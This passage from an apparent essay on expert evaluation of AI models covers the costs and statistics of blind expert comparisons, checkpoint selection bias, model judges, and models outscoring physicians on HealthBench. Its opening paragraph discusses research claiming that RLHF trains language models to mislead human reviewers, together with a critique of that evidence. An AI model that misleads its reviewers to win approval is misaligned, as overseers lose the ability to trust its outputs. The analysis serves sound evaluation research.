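These figures probably exaggerate the effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) found that the software had cut the stories in the reading experiments so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When the critics repaired one of the experiments and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repair the other experiments or repeat the part with human reviewers, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

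Experts' verdicts can also influence a model without entering the reward, when a developer uses them to choose among checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the original model, and experts compare each with the original 780 times. The luckiest checkpoint will win about 53% of its comparisons by chance, and there is a 40% chance that at least one checkpoint will look significantly better than the original. A developer who picks the winner needs new comparisons on new tasks to measure how good it is.

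The usual remedy is to keep some tasks and some experts out of the training process, and to replace them once their verdicts have influenced training. Large developers collect enough expert reviews to do this. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. Setting aside 5% of those reviews would leave more than 35,000 for checks alone.

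### What a comparison costs

The cost of a blind comparison depends mainly on how small an improvement the developer wants to detect. If the new checkpoint is no better than the old one, its win rate is 50%. To detect a true win rate of p, the standard formula for the number of comparisons is

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For p = 0.55, the formula gives about 780 comparisons. At 15 minutes each, they take 195 hours, which costs about $20,500 at Mercor's average rate of $105 an hour.

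Expert review of long pieces of work would probably take more than fifteen minutes. In GDPval, an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the time a professional needed to do the task.

| True win rate of the new version | Comparisons | Cost at 15 minutes each | Cost at 109 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | $5,100 | $37,000 |
| 55% | 780 | $20,500 | $149,000 |
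| 52% | 4,900 | $129,000 | $935,000 |

Careless verdicts further increase the number of comparisons needed. If two experts agree 71% of the time, as in GDPval, and all their disagreements are random mistakes, each expert misjudges about 18% of comparisons. A new version that is really better on 55% of tasks would then win only about 53% of comparisons, and detecting the improvement would take about 1,870 comparisons instead of 780.

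The better a model judge predicts expert verdicts, the more of them it can replace. By Kim's formula, a judge whose ratings have a squared correlation of 0.7 with the experts' would cut 780 expert comparisons to about 230. GDPval's judge agreed with experts only 66% of the time, which gives a squared correlation of roughly 0.1 if wins and losses are about equally common. A judge with that correlation would replace only about 80 of the 780 comparisons.

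The $20,500 cost of a comparison using short answers is still modest for this industry. The company Mechanize estimates that each training task uses $2,400 of computing, so the same money would pay for training on eight or nine tasks. A developer cannot run such a comparison every hour, but could run one halfway through training and another at the end, and read a few dozen attempts in between.

### When the model's answers are better than the expert's

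A harder objection than speed or cost is that experts no longer outperform the model on some tasks, so it is unclear what their opinion is worth. OpenAI tested this with HealthBench by asking physicians to improve on models' answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians who could see and edit answers from September 2024 models improved them, while physicians who wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than unaided physicians, and physicians' edits no longer raised the models' scores.

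The gap between models and physicians has since grown. On HealthBench Professional, a harder test published in 2026, the clinician version of GPT-5.4 scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. About a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

OpenAI built both tests, and both score answers against rubrics, so a physician who cut a padded answer down to what the patient needed might well have lowered its score. Physicians also do not normally write chat messages of this kind. But a third OpenAI study did not depend on rubric scores. One group of physicians wrote answers without AI, and a separate panel rated 3,500 answers from these physicians and several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it considered, and found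 that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed.

These results are good reasons not to train an AI model to imitate physicians' unaided answers. They are weaker evidence against using physicians as reviewers, because a panel of physicians supplied the verdicts in the third study. Reviewing also takes a different skill from writing. An editor, for example, can find a mistake in a text she could not have written.

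When a strong model makes few mistakes, many of a reviewer's objections will be wrong. Suppose 99.6% of 10,000 answers are sound, and a physician objects to 80% of the bad ones and 1% of the sound ones. She will object to 32 bad answers and about 100 sound ones, so about three quarters of her objections will be mistaken. Feeding them straight into the reward would mostly punish sound answers. But a second physician could check all 132 or so objections in about 33 hours, at 15 minutes each, for about $3,500.
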